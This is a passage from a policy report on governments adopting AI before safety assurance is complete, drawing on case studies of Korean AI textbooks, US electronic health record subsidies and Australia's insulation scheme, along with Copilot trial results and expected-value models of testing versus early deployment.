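An executive order instructs federal agencies and does not cancel state laws. States can keep enforcing their AI laws unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them. The order also does not withhold broadband money by itself; the Commerce Department has to write the condition into the funding terms.

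Such a condition would be open to legal challenge. The Supreme Court has held that conditions on federal grants to states must be clear and must relate to the purpose of the money. Congress created the broadband programme in 2021 to connect homes and businesses, without mentioning state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal to link broadband money to a pause on such laws. The administration argues that AI services depend on fast networks, so conflicting state rules undermine the programme's purpose. It can also point out that Congress gave the Commerce Department some discretion over leftover funds.

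The case for uniform national rules is stronger than the case for using the order's funding condition to get them. A small company that sells in every state may have to follow dozens of definitions of high-risk AI, and large competitors can more easily afford the lawyers. Separate rules also waste evaluators' time. If ten states each require their own five-day assessment of a hiring tool, evaluators spend 50 days on it. A single assessment accepted by all ten would take five days and leave 45 for other systems. But the funding condition does not create a shared assessment. If a state repeals its law to keep its broadband money, the company avoids the five-day assessment there, and the tool may go into use without any assessment.

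## What happened in earlier rollouts that outran their checks?

Most of the AI mandates and subsidies described so far are too recent for anyone to know how much harm untested systems will do. Three other programmes have gone far enough to judge. South Korea brought AI textbooks into schools in March 2025 and took away their official status that August. From 2011 the United States paid hospitals billions of dollars to use electronic health records. Australia paid to insulate more than a million homes in 2009 and 2010, and four young workers died. All three governments had some checks, but the checks failed for different reasons.

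### South Korea's AI textbooks

The textbook plan began in June 2023 under President Yoon Suk Yeol and produced 76 titles from about a dozen publishers, according to Futurism. The books were software for maths, English and information technology. They had tests that adapted to the pupil, instant feedback and material that changed in response to the pupil's behaviour, according to the local news site Breeze in Busan. They reached classrooms in March 2025, which left at most 21 months to develop and review them, equip the schools and train the teachers.

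The education ministry allocated $760 million over three years to train teachers, and its guidelines for developers covered the privacy and security of children's data, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025). The Korean Federation of Teachers' Associations welcomed the training money. But the training was brief, and Breeze in Busan reports that most teachers did not feel equipped to manage the technology while teaching.

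Schools soon ran into unreliable devices and network failures that delayed lessons, and some classes went back to printed books in the middle of the semester. Privacy International's *AI-powered textbooks fail to make the grade in South Korea* also reports factual errors, software glitches and heavier workloads for teachers, whom the books were supposed to help. These accounts are good evidence that the digital books were hard to use. They are weaker evidence that the books were less accurate than printed ones, which also contain mistakes, because they don't count the errors or compare the two. Several of the faults were in the schools' equipment, so a review of the textbooks' content would not have caught them.

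The government had planned to make the books compulsory. In January 2025, two months before the launch, it made the first year a voluntary trial after protests from teachers and parents. In the first semester 37 per cent of schools adopted the books, and the rate then fell, according to a Rest of World article that Scroll.in republished. Making the trial voluntary limited the damage because nearly two-thirds of schools avoided the difficult first semester.

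Politics explains a good deal of the reversal. Parliament impeached Yoon, who had championed the textbooks, in December 2024 after he tried to impose martial law. The National Assembly first voted to downgrade the textbooks to supplementary material before they reached classrooms, so errors in lessons cannot have caused that vote. Lee Jae Myung then promised during his presidential campaign to rescind the policy, and he won. Use of the books also followed party lines. In Daegu, where Yoon had received 75 per cent of the vote, 98 per cent of schools used them for at least one subject, compared with 8 per cent in more liberal Sejong, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation. Both cities had the same software, so its quality can't explain so large a gap. Two cities are a small sample, and local education offices may have pressed schools to use or reject the books, though that pressure would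 also be political.

Quality probably still mattered, because a new government can scrap its predecessor's project more easily when teachers dislike it. Asia News Network's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* reports that many teachers and parents criticised the lack of groundwork. Most likely, politics determined when the programme ended, and hasty preparation left it with few defenders. The later fall in uptake does not help separate the two causes, because schools that lost the official textbooks also lost the funding for subscriptions.

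Privacy International puts the cost at more than 1.2 trillion won of public money (about £650 million) and another 800 billion won from the publishers, an average of about 10.5 billion won for each of the 76 titles. The publishers had invested expecting that schools would be required to buy. With 37 per cent of schools buying, a publisher would have to charge each one about 2.7 times as much to recover the same development costs.

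### A records programme with a condition attached

Under the HITECH Act of 2009, the US federal government paid hospitals and doctors for "meaningful use" of electronic health records, but only if they used certified software. Acute care hospitals received about $21 billion, according to Relias Media's *HITECH Incentives Made a Difference in Hospital EHR Adoption*.

Researchers could estimate what the money achieved because some hospitals could not claim it. The American Hospital Association (2016) explains that rehabilitation, psychiatric and long-term care hospitals were ineligible. In a 2017 study, Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals that could claim the money with 851 that could not. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* gives the dates for the comparison.

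| | Yearly rise in adoption, 2008–10 | Yearly rise in adoption, 2011–15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | 3.2 points |

Adoption sped up in both groups, perhaps because the technology improved. The researchers subtracted the change among ineligible hospitals from the change among eligible ones and got an effect of 7.9 percentage points a year (the rounded figures in the table give 7.8). That adds up to roughly 40 percentage points over the five years from 2011 to 2015, which is a very large effect for a subsidy.

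The estimate assumes that, without the subsidy, adoption would have sped up equally in both groups. That is debatable, because psychiatric hospitals need different records from general ones. The method overstates the subsidy's effect if general hospitals were about to buy these systems anyway, and understates it if ineligible hospitals bought them partly because their neighbours had. An earlier study covering 2009 to 2013, summarised by the American Hospital Association, found a similar result. Eligible hospitals were more likely to have at least a basic system and to exchange health information electronically.

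Neither study shows whether patients became safer, because both measured what systems hospitals had and how they used them. An electronic record can warn a doctor about a dangerous combination of drugs, but a confusing menu can lead the doctor to order the wrong drug. A hospital would count as an adopter in either case. Adler-Milstein and Jha warned that "real challenges remain" with usability and exchanging data between systems, according to Healthcare Dive.

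### How a vendor allegedly passed the certification test

To get certified, a vendor had to declare that its software met the government's criteria and pass a test by an approved body, as Becker's Hospital Review's *EHR vendor, executives to pay $155M for allegedly misrepresenting software’s capabilities* explains. One criterion was that the software could retrieve any drug code from a complete database. These codes let different computers refer to the same medicine.

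According to RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks Not the First EHR Vendor Nabbed by the Feds*, the government alleged that eClinicalWorks, one of the country's largest electronic health record vendors, typed the 16 codes that the test required directly into its software, so the product could pass without the capability the test was meant to measure. MedCity News (2017) reports that the complaint also alleged that the software did not reliably record orders for diagnostic imaging and that the company paid customers at least $392,000 in kickbacks for promoting it.

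In 2017 the company and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle the case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*. The company also entered into an integrity agreement with the health department's inspector general (American Hospital Association, 2017). The case concerned false claims for public money, so the settlement does not establish how many patients, if any, the faults harmed. It also does not prove the allegations in the way a trial would.

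The case is a real example of the sham test in the incentive model, and the vendor allegedly passed because it knew the questions. If the tester had instead picked 16 codes at random and kept them secret, software that could retrieve a share *p* of all codes would have passed with probability *p*¹⁶. It would pass about 3 per cent of the time if a fifth of the codes were missing, but 44 per cent of the time if one in 20 were missing. Secret questions would therefore have exposed the alleged shortcut, but a 16-question test would still miss many smaller gaps.

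Buyers had little chance of noticing that the software could not find thousands of codes, because a doctor sees only the drug being prescribed. RACmonitor reports that customers who relied on the certificate submitted false claims for federal money themselves. A former employee prompted the investigation and received $30 million of the settlement. By the time of the settlement, the government had been paying for certified systems for about six years.

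The certification rule was still of some use because it gave the government a specific standard to enforce and a legal way to recover money, which most of the AI subsidies in the previous section lack. One vendor's alleged cheating also doesn't show that the other certificates were worthless.

### Australia's start date

The Australian insulation programme is unusually well documented because it led to at least eight inquiries, including a Royal Commission that reported in 2014. It began as an emergency measure during the global financial crisis. In late January 2009, the prime minister's department gave two environment officials a holiday weekend to design and cost a plan for insulating ceilings across the country. It told them not to consult the industry, according to *The Best Laid Plans* (Padula, 2017), a case study for teaching public managers.

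The officials recommended a five-year rollout through large contractors who would have to train their workers. They wanted to test the arrangement in some regions before extending it to others. The government wanted jobs sooner. On 3 February Prime Minister Kevin Rudd announced a scheme lasting two and a half years, with the main phase starting on 1 July. It would pay up to A$1,600 per home. The average job cost about A$1,200, so most households would pay nothing.

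The insulation industry had been fitting about 70,000 existing homes a year. The plan implied a fifteen-fold increase, according to Architecture & Design, which reproduces the Commission's main findings. Actual growth was faster. ANAO's *Home Insulation Program* (2010), the national auditor's report, says the government made 1.16 million payments during the 31-week main phase. That is about 37,000 a week, compared with roughly 1,350 installations a week before the scheme. The number of firms rose from around 200 to 10,834.

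At a meeting with the environment department's team on 31 March, officials from the prime minister's department and its coordinator-general's office proposed that householders choose any registered installer, whom the government would pay directly. They doubted that the regional contracts could be ready by 1 July, and they wanted small firms to be able to take part. Kevin Keeffe, who managed the project, described the proposal as a fait accompli. The coordinator-general, Mike Mrdak, said he had raised the possibility of a later start several times with Mark Arbib, the politician overseeing delivery of the stimulus. Arbib did not remember this.

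The new arrangement removed several safeguards at once. It no longer had large contractors to train workers and answer for their safety, and it could not be opened one region at a time. Householders no longer paid first and claimed the money back, so they had less reason to check what they were buying. According to the ANAO, an installer could submit any number of claims.

### What happened to the training rule and the warnings

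The environment department and the industry had both recommended compulsory training for everyone new to the work. Queensland's state coroner, Barnes (2013), wrote in *Inquest into the deaths of Matthew James Fuller, Rueben Kelly Barnes* that the tight timetable prevented this. Instead, only supervisors had to show competence, through experience, a trade qualification or an insulation course. The rules never defined supervision. Casey (2024) reports in *Analysing policy success and failure in Australia* that some supervisors dropped untrained workers at a house and collected them when the job was done. Installers did not all have to show competence until February 2010, the month the scheme closed.

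Officials knew about the electrical danger before the main phase began. In mid-February 2009, Peter Ruz of the main manufacturers' association told them about deaths in New Zealand. Three people there had died in 2007 after driving staples through live cables while fitting foil insulation under their floors, and New Zealand had banned metal staples for this work the same year. Ruz repeated the warning by email the next day.

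Keeffe's team considered the deaths and decided that they did not affect the design. It reasoned that the New Zealand victims were untrained householders, whereas Australia would have compulsory training, supervision and licensed brokers. The argument was reasonable in February, although Padula notes that a professional installer had also died in New Zealand two years earlier. By July the brokers and the compulsory training were gone, so the argument no longer applied. An AI assessment can go out of date in the same way if an agency approves a system because a trained person will check its output, and later cuts the training.

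In March the electrical contractors' association also wrote to warn the environment minister, Peter Garrett, that installers were creating a danger by covering light fittings. The department did not invite the association to its next meeting on training. In April state agencies warned that such rapid growth would bring in unskilled labour. The department's own risk assessment that month listed 18 extreme or high risks, but the department assured Garrett that it could manage them.

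The advisers were partly assessing risks to the government rather than to installers. Margaret Coaldrake, the consultant who helped prepare the risk assessment, concentrated on risks to the federal government because, in her words, it "cannot manage a risk for someone else". A Mr Hoitink, who wrote a document on the legal risks, thought that a dead or injured installer was unlikely to lead to a case against the government, SBS reports. He also believed that competence requirements had dealt with the danger to installers. Under this approach, a fatal accident could rank as a modest risk because the government would not have to pay for it.

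Officials also relied on others to catch what they missed. They expected the states to enforce workplace safety law but never asked whether the states had enough inspectors. They expected householders to check the work, although few people can judge an installation in their own roof and most had paid nothing for it. The department planned to catch remaining problems through audits, but most audit work did not start until mid-August. By March 2010 inspectors had examined 13,808 roofs, about one for every 84 payments.

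### The deaths and the decision to stop

Matthew Fuller, aged 25, died on 14 October 2009, twelve days after starting his job. He was stapling foil when a metal staple pierced an electrical cable. Electric shocks also killed a 16-year-old in November and a 22-year-old the following February. The coroner found that all three had limited experience and minimal supervision, and that the power was on in all three houses. Climate Control News reported that a fourth worker died from heat exhaustion and that there were 224 house fires.

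Garrett did not ban foil insulation immediately after Fuller's death because he was waiting to learn the full circumstances, according to The New Daily's *Insulation death ‘gutted’ Garrett* (2014). SBS reports that Rudd told the Commission nobody had advised him to suspend the scheme. The government banned foil in early February 2010 and closed the scheme on 19 February, 128 days after the first death.

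A quick ban on foil might have saved the 22-year-old, who was also installing it, but it would not have saved the 16-year-old, who was laying fibreglass. A rule to switch off the power could have prevented all three electrocutions, though Padula points out that working without mains power can make it harder to fit the material and get rid of heat in an already hot roof. The government could have suspended work while it considered these options, without knowing everything about Fuller's death.

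The Conversation's *Tragic accidents by design* reports that the Royal Commissioner, Ian Hanger, concluded that a properly designed and implemented programme would have prevented all the deaths. He wrote that "planning was sacrificed to speed" and listed seven failings, including the start date, the choice of an ill-equipped department, the use of foil, the relaxed training rules and the late audits.

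Some people dispute this account. Independent Australia calculates that four deaths in 1,108,151 installations is a rate of 3.6 per million, and notes that nobody knows the rate before 2009. Each job may therefore have been no more dangerous than before, with the country simply doing far more of them. At that rate, the old industry would have had about one death every four years, so even a few years without a death would be weak evidence that it was safer. But Hanger's conclusion does not depend on whether the rate rose, because trained workers who switched off the power would have been safer either way.

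Brennan (2014), in *The Royal Commission into the Home Insulation Program*, argues that Hanger overlooked the states' own duty to enforce safety and training laws. This is a fair criticism of how the Commission divided the blame. The coroner recommended a review of how state safety agencies had responded. But a federal government that multiplies an industry's output still has reason to check whether the existing inspectors can cope.

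### What the insulation programme achieved

The insulation scheme had some success. The ANAO reports estimates that it created 6,000 to 10,000 jobs, though these ended sooner than planned. Australia was also one of the few developed economies to avoid a recession, but the scheme was too small a part of the A$42 billion stimulus plan to explain much of that.

About 29 per cent of the inspected installations had faults, from minor defects to serious safety problems. The auditor put the cost of checking and repairing homes at A$424 million, or 29 cents for every dollar of subsidy in the main phase. A later analysis by CSIRO, the national science agency, found that 24 per cent of homes did not meet building standards. CSIRO warned that this figure did not measure the risk of fire, according to Architecture & Design. The government had predicted that the scheme would save almost 50 million tonnes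 of greenhouse gases by 2020, but Casey cites later estimates as low as 6 million.

Hanger found that the scheme's sudden closure also "wreaked havoc" on established firms. Greg Rashleigh, who ran an insulation business, had invested in a new manufacturing mill after Garrett assured the industry that the scheme would last its full term or until the money ran out. Like the Korean textbook publishers, these firms had put money into a market that the government created and then took away. Suppliers in that position have a strong reason to oppose a pause, even when they agree there is a safety problem.

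At around the same time, the same government began sending installers into pensioners' homes to fit digital television boxes and, where necessary, aerials. These workers also had to climb onto roofs and into ceilings, in a trade with little regulation. But the government started this scheme in one town, extended it in stages until the end of 2013, used main contractors throughout, and revised the contracts as it learned. The scheme converted about 330,000 households. Fewer than 1.5 per cent of them complained, and nobody was killed or seriously injured.

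Casey attributes much of the difference to the slower pace, but other explanations are possible. The television scheme was far smaller, and officials introduced much of its safety regime after the insulation deaths had shown them what could go wrong. One inspector still found a man on a roof with no safety equipment. Casey acknowledges that he helped create the scheme and wrote its Cabinet submission. His account shows that a staged rollout can incorporate lessons, but not how many injuries the staging alone prevented.

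### Warnings, the power to stop and the time it took

The table compares what people knew in advance, who could act on it and how long the faults took to surface.

| | South Korea: AI textbooks | United States: health records | Australia: home insulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people knew beforehand | Teachers and parents had objected to the lack of groundwork | The vendor allegedly knew its software fell short and hid this from the certifier | Officials knew of the New Zealand deaths and had listed 18 serious risks |
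| Main check | Guidelines for developers, then a voluntary trial | A vendor's declaration and a certification test | Registration of installers, competent supervisors and later audits |
| Who could stop it | Each school, from January 2025; the ministry; parliament | The certifier and the government, once they knew | The environment minister and the prime minister |
| How faults surfaced | Teachers and pupils met them in the first semester | A former employee reported them; the settlement came about six years after payments began | A worker died 15 weeks into the main phase |
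| What followed | The books lost textbook status about five months after launch | $155 million settlement and an integrity agreement | Closure 128 days after the first death |

Better information before the launch would have helped most in the American case. The Australian government already had most of the information it needed, but the officials who worried about safety could not move the start date. The Korean ministry faced objections too, and it let schools act on their own doubts by making the trial voluntary.

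How quickly a fault was found depended largely on who encountered it first. A teacher can recognise a wrong answer in a maths book, and the school can stop using the book the same day, but a householder cannot usually tell whether foil is touching a cable. Clinicians had even less chance of spotting a missing drug code, because the software appeared to work and had an official certificate.

The harms also differed greatly in severity. Pupils who have a bad semester with a textbook lose some learning, which a teacher can often make up for later, but the deaths in Australia could not be undone. A short trial that was adequate for the textbooks would therefore have been a poor precedent for the insulation programme, even if both had the same proportion of faults.

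### How far the comparison with AI holds

Governments hold royal commissions into disasters but rarely into programmes that went well, so these cases are more useful for understanding how a rushed rollout can fail than for predicting how often one will. The US records programme also greatly increased adoption, and nobody has shown that most of the certified products were unsafe.

AI faults can be harder to notice than a house fire. Suppose an update raises a system's error rate on benefit claims from 5 to 7 per cent. An office handling 10,000 claims a month would make 200 more mistakes each month, but each would look like an ordinary decision. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise with a standard statistical test, the office would need to recheck about 2,200 claims from before the update and as many from after it. Without rechecking, the mistakes could continue for years, as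 the alleged fault in the drug codes might have if the former employee had kept quiet.

Insulation changes little after it is installed, so a careful inspection stays useful far longer than a test of an AI model that its supplier keeps updating. But updates can also fix faults quickly. A publisher can correct a factual error in a digital textbook for every school at once, whereas Australia planned to inspect at least 200,000 homes individually.

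A government that runs its agents through one central platform, like the UAE's FedAI, can withdraw a faulty one remotely, a large advantage over products installed in roofs. A firm that has installed an open-source agent such as OpenClaw on its own computers has to deal with a fault itself, and it may not hear about it.

Switching a system off does not correct the decisions it has already made. If a system decides 10,000 cases a month and gets 4 per cent wrong, and the government takes as long to stop it as Australia took after Fuller's death, about 1,700 people will have received a wrong decision. Someone then has to find those people and reopen their cases, and the agency needs another way to do the work in the meantime. Korean teachers could return to printed books because they still had them, but an office that has dismissed its caseworkers may have to keep using a system it no longer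 trusts.

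## When is it right to adopt before assurance is complete?

One of several reasons people give for adopting AI before testing is complete is that the harm from delay is hard to see. Rushed rollouts lead to inquiries, but nobody investigates an agency for spending an extra year testing a useful tool. The people who waited longer for a permit or a payment in the meantime rarely know they could have had it sooner.

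### The arguments for going early

Many people already get slow or poor service, and delaying adoption prolongs it. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said that time saved by AI lets civil servants focus on "faster, more personalized support where it really counts" (ITPro, *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks*). Slow processing can also bring cases close to their legal time limits. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes an office handling disciplinary cases in the health department of Brazil's Federal District, which received a batch close to its limit in August 2023. Staff issued 69 rulings that month, some of them on their days off, and saved every case in the batch.

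Another argument is that some faults appear only in use. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a regulator who can find out whether AI is harmful only by letting people adopt it. In the model, wider use makes a hidden harm more likely to be discovered. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, can search every file that a user has permission to open, including files the user should never have been given access to. Testing the model alone would miss this problem, because the mistake is in the department's own settings.

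Officials may also be too cautious unless someone pushes them. The federal technologists Brookings interviewed said successful projects depended on a supervisor who explicitly gave them room to experiment. Brookings adds that AI changes so fast a pilot may be obsolete before it reaches full scale.

Delaying official adoption doesn't stop staff from using AI. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in March 2025 for *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* In the EU, 65 per cent of respondents used generative AI, but only 19 per cent said their organisation had adopted AI. Staff whose employer provides no tool are likely to use consumer products on consumer terms, so an agency that waits may get more unchecked use than one that adopts. The survey recruited people online and in English, which probably overstates use, but the gap is large. Official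 rules don't reach all staff, though. Only 8 per cent of the British respondents had heard of their government's framework for generative AI, more than a year after its publication.

The last argument is that waiting helps rivals. It underlies Pete Hegseth's claim that slowness is the greater risk for the Pentagon. Brookings notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations also cited national competitiveness as a reason to use AI in civilian agencies.

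### What the British trials measured

All but the last of these arguments assume that the tools help. The largest public-sector trial gave Copilot to 20,000 British civil servants in 12 organisations from October to December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The figure comes from 7,115 people who estimated their own time savings by choosing from a list of ranges. The trial had no comparison group, and Microsoft added features while it was running.

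In a written statement published by UK Parliament (2025), a minister called the methodology "robust". In a press release, the UK government said the savings were equivalent to giving 1,130 people a full year back every year, which matches 20,000 people each saving 13 days if a working year has 230 days. But about a fifth of licence holders did not use Copilot in a typical month, while only 2 per cent of survey respondents said they had never used it. If the inactive fifth saved no time, the figure falls to about 900, even if everyone else estimated their savings correctly.

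The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, examined its own 1,000 licences more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). For a week, 300 staff kept a diary of their Copilot tasks. The analysts then counted as a loss any time spent on output that nobody used, or on tasks that people did only because they had Copilot. After this correction, the average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours per task to 0.6. Generating images went from a saving of an hour and a half to a loss of half an hour. Drafting a document still saved 1.3 hours.

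The department found no robust evidence that these savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot noticed no improvement in the work of those who had it. But it interviewed only six such colleagues, and it said productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation. The result therefore shows that a department can report large time savings without knowing whether it gets more done, but not that productivity stayed flat.

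The department's usage logs also give reason to doubt the cross-government average saving of 26 minutes a day. Its licence holders averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day, so each action would have to save about 23 minutes to match that average. Summarising a long report might save that much, but polishing an email would not. Staff elsewhere may have used Copilot more.

The evaluators also watched 11 people do set tasks, six of them with Copilot.

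| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are far too few for precise estimates, and AI models have improved greatly since then. But the slides are a useful warning, because a survey of time saved would have counted them as a success.

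The Department for Work and Pensions had a better design, since it compared 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 staff who had no licence. Its report, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), estimates that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The estimate was 10 minutes before adjusting for differences between the groups, and nearly all of the increase came from adjusting for people's interest in AI. The department argues that enthusiasts spend longer on such tasks anyway, which would hide part of the benefit. But it measured this interest near the end of the trial, when months of using Copilot could already have changed it. Adjusting for something the tool itself affects can distort the result, so a range of 10 to 19 minutes is safer.

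In a trial with over 1,000 technical staff in 50 public bodies, programmers reported that AI coding assistants saved them an average of 56 minutes a day, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*.

### Time saved is not yet a better service

Kyle is right only if staff spend the saved minutes on something that improves the service. The Government Digital Service could not establish how people had used the time. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89 per cent of those who saved time said they had moved on to other work. But the trial covered only head-office staff, not those in Jobcentres, so it provides very little evidence about whether claimants got faster or better help.

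The two Brazilian cases come closer, because Gomes measured processing times in the government's official records system. He trained staff in a 20-hour course, and they used free versions of commercial chatbots, with a person reviewing every document. At the health department's office, the average processing time fell 18 per cent, from 17.9 days in 2023 to 14.7 in 2024. At a second office, which checks contracts and spending for the economic development department, the average fell from 34 days in 2024 to 17 in 2025.

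Waiting times did fall, but AI may not have caused all of the reduction. Neither office had a comparison group, and both got a new manager and reorganised their workflows at the same time. Gomes, who was that manager, had also designed the method and taught the course, and he acknowledges that he cannot isolate the method's effect. The first office handled 10 per cent fewer cases in the second year, which alone could shorten a queue. The time for one type of case there fell from 17.8 days to 0.8, which better workflow probably explains more easily than faster drafting. The second office provides stronger evidence because it handled 31 per cent more cases in half the time.

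The best experiment comes from a private company, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which its customer service agents received AI suggestions that they could use, edit or ignore. Chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but the suggestions did not reduce the number of customers who had to try again, which was the objective measure of quality. The best agents' ratings fell, and more of their customers had to try again. A ministry that tracked only average speed and satisfaction would have missed both problems.

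### Waiting against deploying, in numbers

Suppose an agency will use a tool for up to 24 months. The tool has an 80 per cent chance of being good and producing 10 units of benefit a month, and a 20 per cent chance of being harmful and producing 30 units of harm a month. A perfect test takes three months. If the agency waits for the result, it launches the tool only if it is good and has 21 months left to use it, so the expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 10 × 21 = 168 units.

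If the agency deploys at once, a good tool yields benefits for all 24 months, for an expected benefit of 192. The agency must subtract the expected harm, which is 0.2 × 30 = 6 for each month a harmful tool would stay in use. The table shows the net value when a harmful tool does 30 in harm a month and when it does 60.

| Strategy | Harm of 30 a month | Harm of 60 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Wait three months for the test | 168 | 168 |
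| Deploy now, withdraw a harmful tool after three months | 174 | 156 |
| Deploy now, withdraw it after four months | 168 | 144 |
| Deploy now, withdraw it after twelve months | 120 | 48 |

With the lower harm, the strategies break even if the agency withdraws the tool after four months. With the higher harm, they break even at two months, so waiting is better even if the agency withdraws the tool after three.

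In general, deploying first is better when

*pbw* > (1 − *p*)*hm*.

Here *p* is the chance that the tool is good, *b* its monthly benefit, *w* the number of months the test would take, *h* the monthly harm from a bad tool, and *m* the number of months until the agency withdraws it. The 24 months cancel out, so the fact that a tool will soon be obsolete doesn't strengthen the case for skipping the test, as long as the tool would outlast both the test and the time needed to withdraw it.

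The result depends heavily on the chance of harm. If that chance is 30 per cent instead of 20, waiting yields 147 and deploying with withdrawal after three months yields 141. Few agencies could tell before a test whether the chance was 20 or 30 per cent.

Withdrawal also has costs that the table leaves out. If an agency has to spend 30 on finding the people affected and reopening their cases, this adds an expected cost of 6, which eliminates the advantage of deploying now. Early adoption is therefore a reasonable risk only if the agency can detect a harmful tool quickly, actually withdraw it, and tolerate the harm done before then.

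### If the test can miss the fault

Assuming a perfect test favors waiting. Suppose instead that half of the harmful tools pass the test because their faults appear only in use. An agency that waits must then still monitor the tools it adopts, and the break-even point moves from four months to eight. With the higher harm of 60 and withdrawal after three months, deploying now yields 156 and waiting yields 150, so Gans's point can change the better choice from waiting to deploying now.

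In Gans's model, the regulator learns nothing by waiting. Suppose there are two equal periods with no discounting, and the payoff in each is 10 if the tool is harmless and −30 if it is harmful. If *μ* is the chance of harm, the expected value of full adoption is 10 − 40*μ* in the first period and 10(1 − *μ*) in the second, because by then the regulator will have withdrawn a harmful tool. The total is positive as long as *μ* is below 40 per cent. Without learning, the limit would be 25 per cent. (The formula in Gans's January 2024 draft gives a higher limit, apparently because of a sign error.) If adoption is irreversible and the chance of harm is 20 per cent, the best starting level is about two-thirds of full scale.

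Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend gradual adoption in a model where society learns about the risks over time. Gans attributes much of his disagreement with them to their assumption that this learning happens without any adoption. Whether that assumption holds depends on the type of fault. Laboratory tests can show whether an AI system invents drug doses, but they may not reveal that tired staff stop checking the doses.

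In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning and assume that an expansion in use is irreversible. They find that regulators can best guarantee against bad outcomes by limiting how fast use can grow and adjusting that limit as evidence arrives.

The worked example gives a similar result if the agency gives the tool to a tenth of its users during the three-month test and this reveals the faults that the test would miss. With a harm of 60, the expected value is about 167, better than either waiting or a full launch. This assumes that a tenth of the users is enough to reveal those faults, but a rare fault may need many more. Some agencies already work this way. The Department for Business and Trade's *10 things we learned running rapid AI experiments* (2026) describes closed-off spaces for experiments and tight control over how long each prototype runs.

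### An internal drafting tool

The case for adopting early is strongest for a tool that helps staff write memos. A colleague can correct a bad draft, the harm is usually small, and the agency can drop the tool by letting the licences expire. Many staff will use a chatbot even if the agency waits, so keeping AI out is the weakest reason to wait.

Supporters of early adoption make two doubtful assumptions, that staff will check the output and that the tool will remain a drafting tool. At the Department for Business and Trade, 22 per cent of diary-keepers noticed Copilot presenting false information as fact. Another 43 per cent noticed none, either because there was none or because they missed it. Some users had not read the security guidance, while others were so unsure of the rules that they used Copilot less than they could have. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, clinicians used general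 chatbots to write clinical notes.

Withdrawing a tool may also be harder than cancelling its licence. In the cross-government trial, 82 per cent of users said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot.

### A benefits decision

Deciding who gets a benefit is different, mainly because a rise in errors takes a long time to detect. Spotting a rise from 5 to 7 per cent requires rechecking about 2,200 later claims. An office that rechecks 200 a month would need 11 months, far longer than the four months in the example.

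Finding a fault doesn't guarantee that a government will stop using the system, either. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was automated but did not use modern AI, wrongly calculated welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income. Newspapers were reporting complaints by January 2017, but the government did not abandon the method until November 2019.

The argument that faults appear only in use is also weaker here, because an agency can run the tool on real claims while caseworkers continue to make the decisions, then compare the results. This would reveal many of the tool's errors without putting any claimant at risk, though it would not show how caseworkers behave once they rely on the tool.

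The case for waiting is weak if it assumes that the existing service is safe. Suppose caseworkers get 5 per cent of 10,000 monthly claims wrong and the tool would get 3 per cent wrong. Each month of delay then means 200 more wrong decisions. That is a good reason to start comparing their error rates immediately and finish quickly, but nobody can know that the tool's rate is lower until the comparison is done.

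### A military use

A chatbot that drafts military paperwork should be assessed like other drafting tools. By contrast, withdrawing a system that helps choose targets prevents further mistakes but cannot undo the harm already done. Suppose a faulty system does all its harm in a single strike soon after launch. Deploying now instead of waiting three months gains 24 in expected benefits, so it is worse than waiting if that harm exceeds 120 (0.2 × 120 = 24), even if the system is withdrawn immediately after the strike.

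Rivalry can make it better to adopt early. In the example with a harm of 60 and withdrawal after three months, waiting is better by 12. If a rival's progress adds 4 to the loss from each month of delay, that advantage disappears. The added loss could be much larger during a war, and a commander who is losing soldiers every week has a strong case for using an imperfect system.

The rivalry argument is weaker in peacetime. If both sides skip their tests to get ahead, neither gains much on the other and both end up with less reliable weapons. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model also gives a reason to distrust whoever makes the argument. In the model, those who gain more than others from a technology, or ignore the harm it does to others, tend to expand it too fast. An armed force fits that description when its mistakes would mostly kill foreign civilians.

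The cautious side's weakest assumption is that tests resemble combat. An enemy will jam sensors, disguise vehicles and look for inputs that confuse the system, so a weapon can pass every trial and still fail in its first week of combat. More realistic trials can reduce that risk, but an enemy will adapt to whatever they cover.

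## Which safety conditions could a mandate or subsidy carry?

A government that orders or pays for AI adoption can make recipients look for harmful systems and switch them off, because it decides which systems count towards a target and when to release the money. The table lists eight conditions a government could attach.

| Condition | What the recipient must do | Who checks | What follows failure |
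|---|---|---|---|
| Count only assessed systems | Finish an assessment before reporting a system as adopted | A central unit that reads a sample of assessments | The system earns no credit towards the target |
| Staged payment | Complete each step, such as a test, before claiming the next instalment | The office that pays | Later instalments stop |
| Preference for assessed products | Choose an assessed product where one suits the job, or explain why not | Purchasing officials, then auditors | The buyer has to justify the purchase or run it again |
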